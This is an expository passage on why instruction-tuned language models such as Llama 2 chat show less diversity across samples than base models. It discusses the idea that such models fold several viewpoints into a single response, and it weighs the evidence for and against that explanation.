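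### Several viewpoints in one response

Tuned models often include alternatives when they answer questions of opinion. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics. They sampled five responses to each question, and GPT-4 classified each response as yes, no, both or other. The base model usually took one side, while the chat model usually presented both.

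By the usual measures, the chat model's responses were less diverse than the base model's. Its five responses to a question had more words in common, with an overlap of 0.36 compared with 0.17, and took the same stance more consistently. But its average response was also longer, at 412 words compared with 37, which left room for points that the base model spread over several responses.

Lake and colleagues call this a shift from distributional pluralism, where different views appear in different responses, to Overton pluralism, where one response covers a range of views. Wagner and Abend think we should expect this from a model that gives the best response it can. If the best response to a controversial question describes both sides, the model should give that response every time.

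Suppose one model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while another always explains both positions. If we count stances across samples, the first model's answers vary as much as flips of a fair coin, and the second's don't vary at all. But a person who asks once gets only one side from the first model and both sides from the second. Low diversity across samples therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped expressing a viewpoint.

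To check whether useful content had disappeared, Lake and colleagues took 50 open-ended questions and looked for information in the base model's responses that was missing from the chat model's. They also had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base response was. Base responses with a lot of information that the chat model had left out tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat model had covered. Lake and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent loss of diversity came from dropping poor content and combining the rest. This is reasonable evidence for Llama 2, but the model is small and old, and GPT-4's ratings may favour the style of a tuned model.

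A response that presents both sides can also omit how common or well supported each one is. It might read the same whether the base model's answers split 50/50 or 95/5. Such a response lists the viewpoints without their probabilities, whereas "Edmund Barton. I'm 78% sure" gives a probability but no alternatives. Wagner and Abend's example of a good response about the shape of the Earth avoids this problem by stating that most people believe the Earth is round, that the evidence supports them, and that a minority disagrees.

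Combining viewpoints can explain only some losses of diversity. A model can't merge ten stories into one that gives the reader the same choice, and a response that discusses every number from 1 to 100 isn't a random draw. Even on contested opinions, combining viewpoints doesn't fully explain the loss in newer models. Responses that all survey the same views could account for some of the diversity that Olmo 3's Think model lost on such prompts. But its responses still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, which would be unlikely if they all presented both sides.
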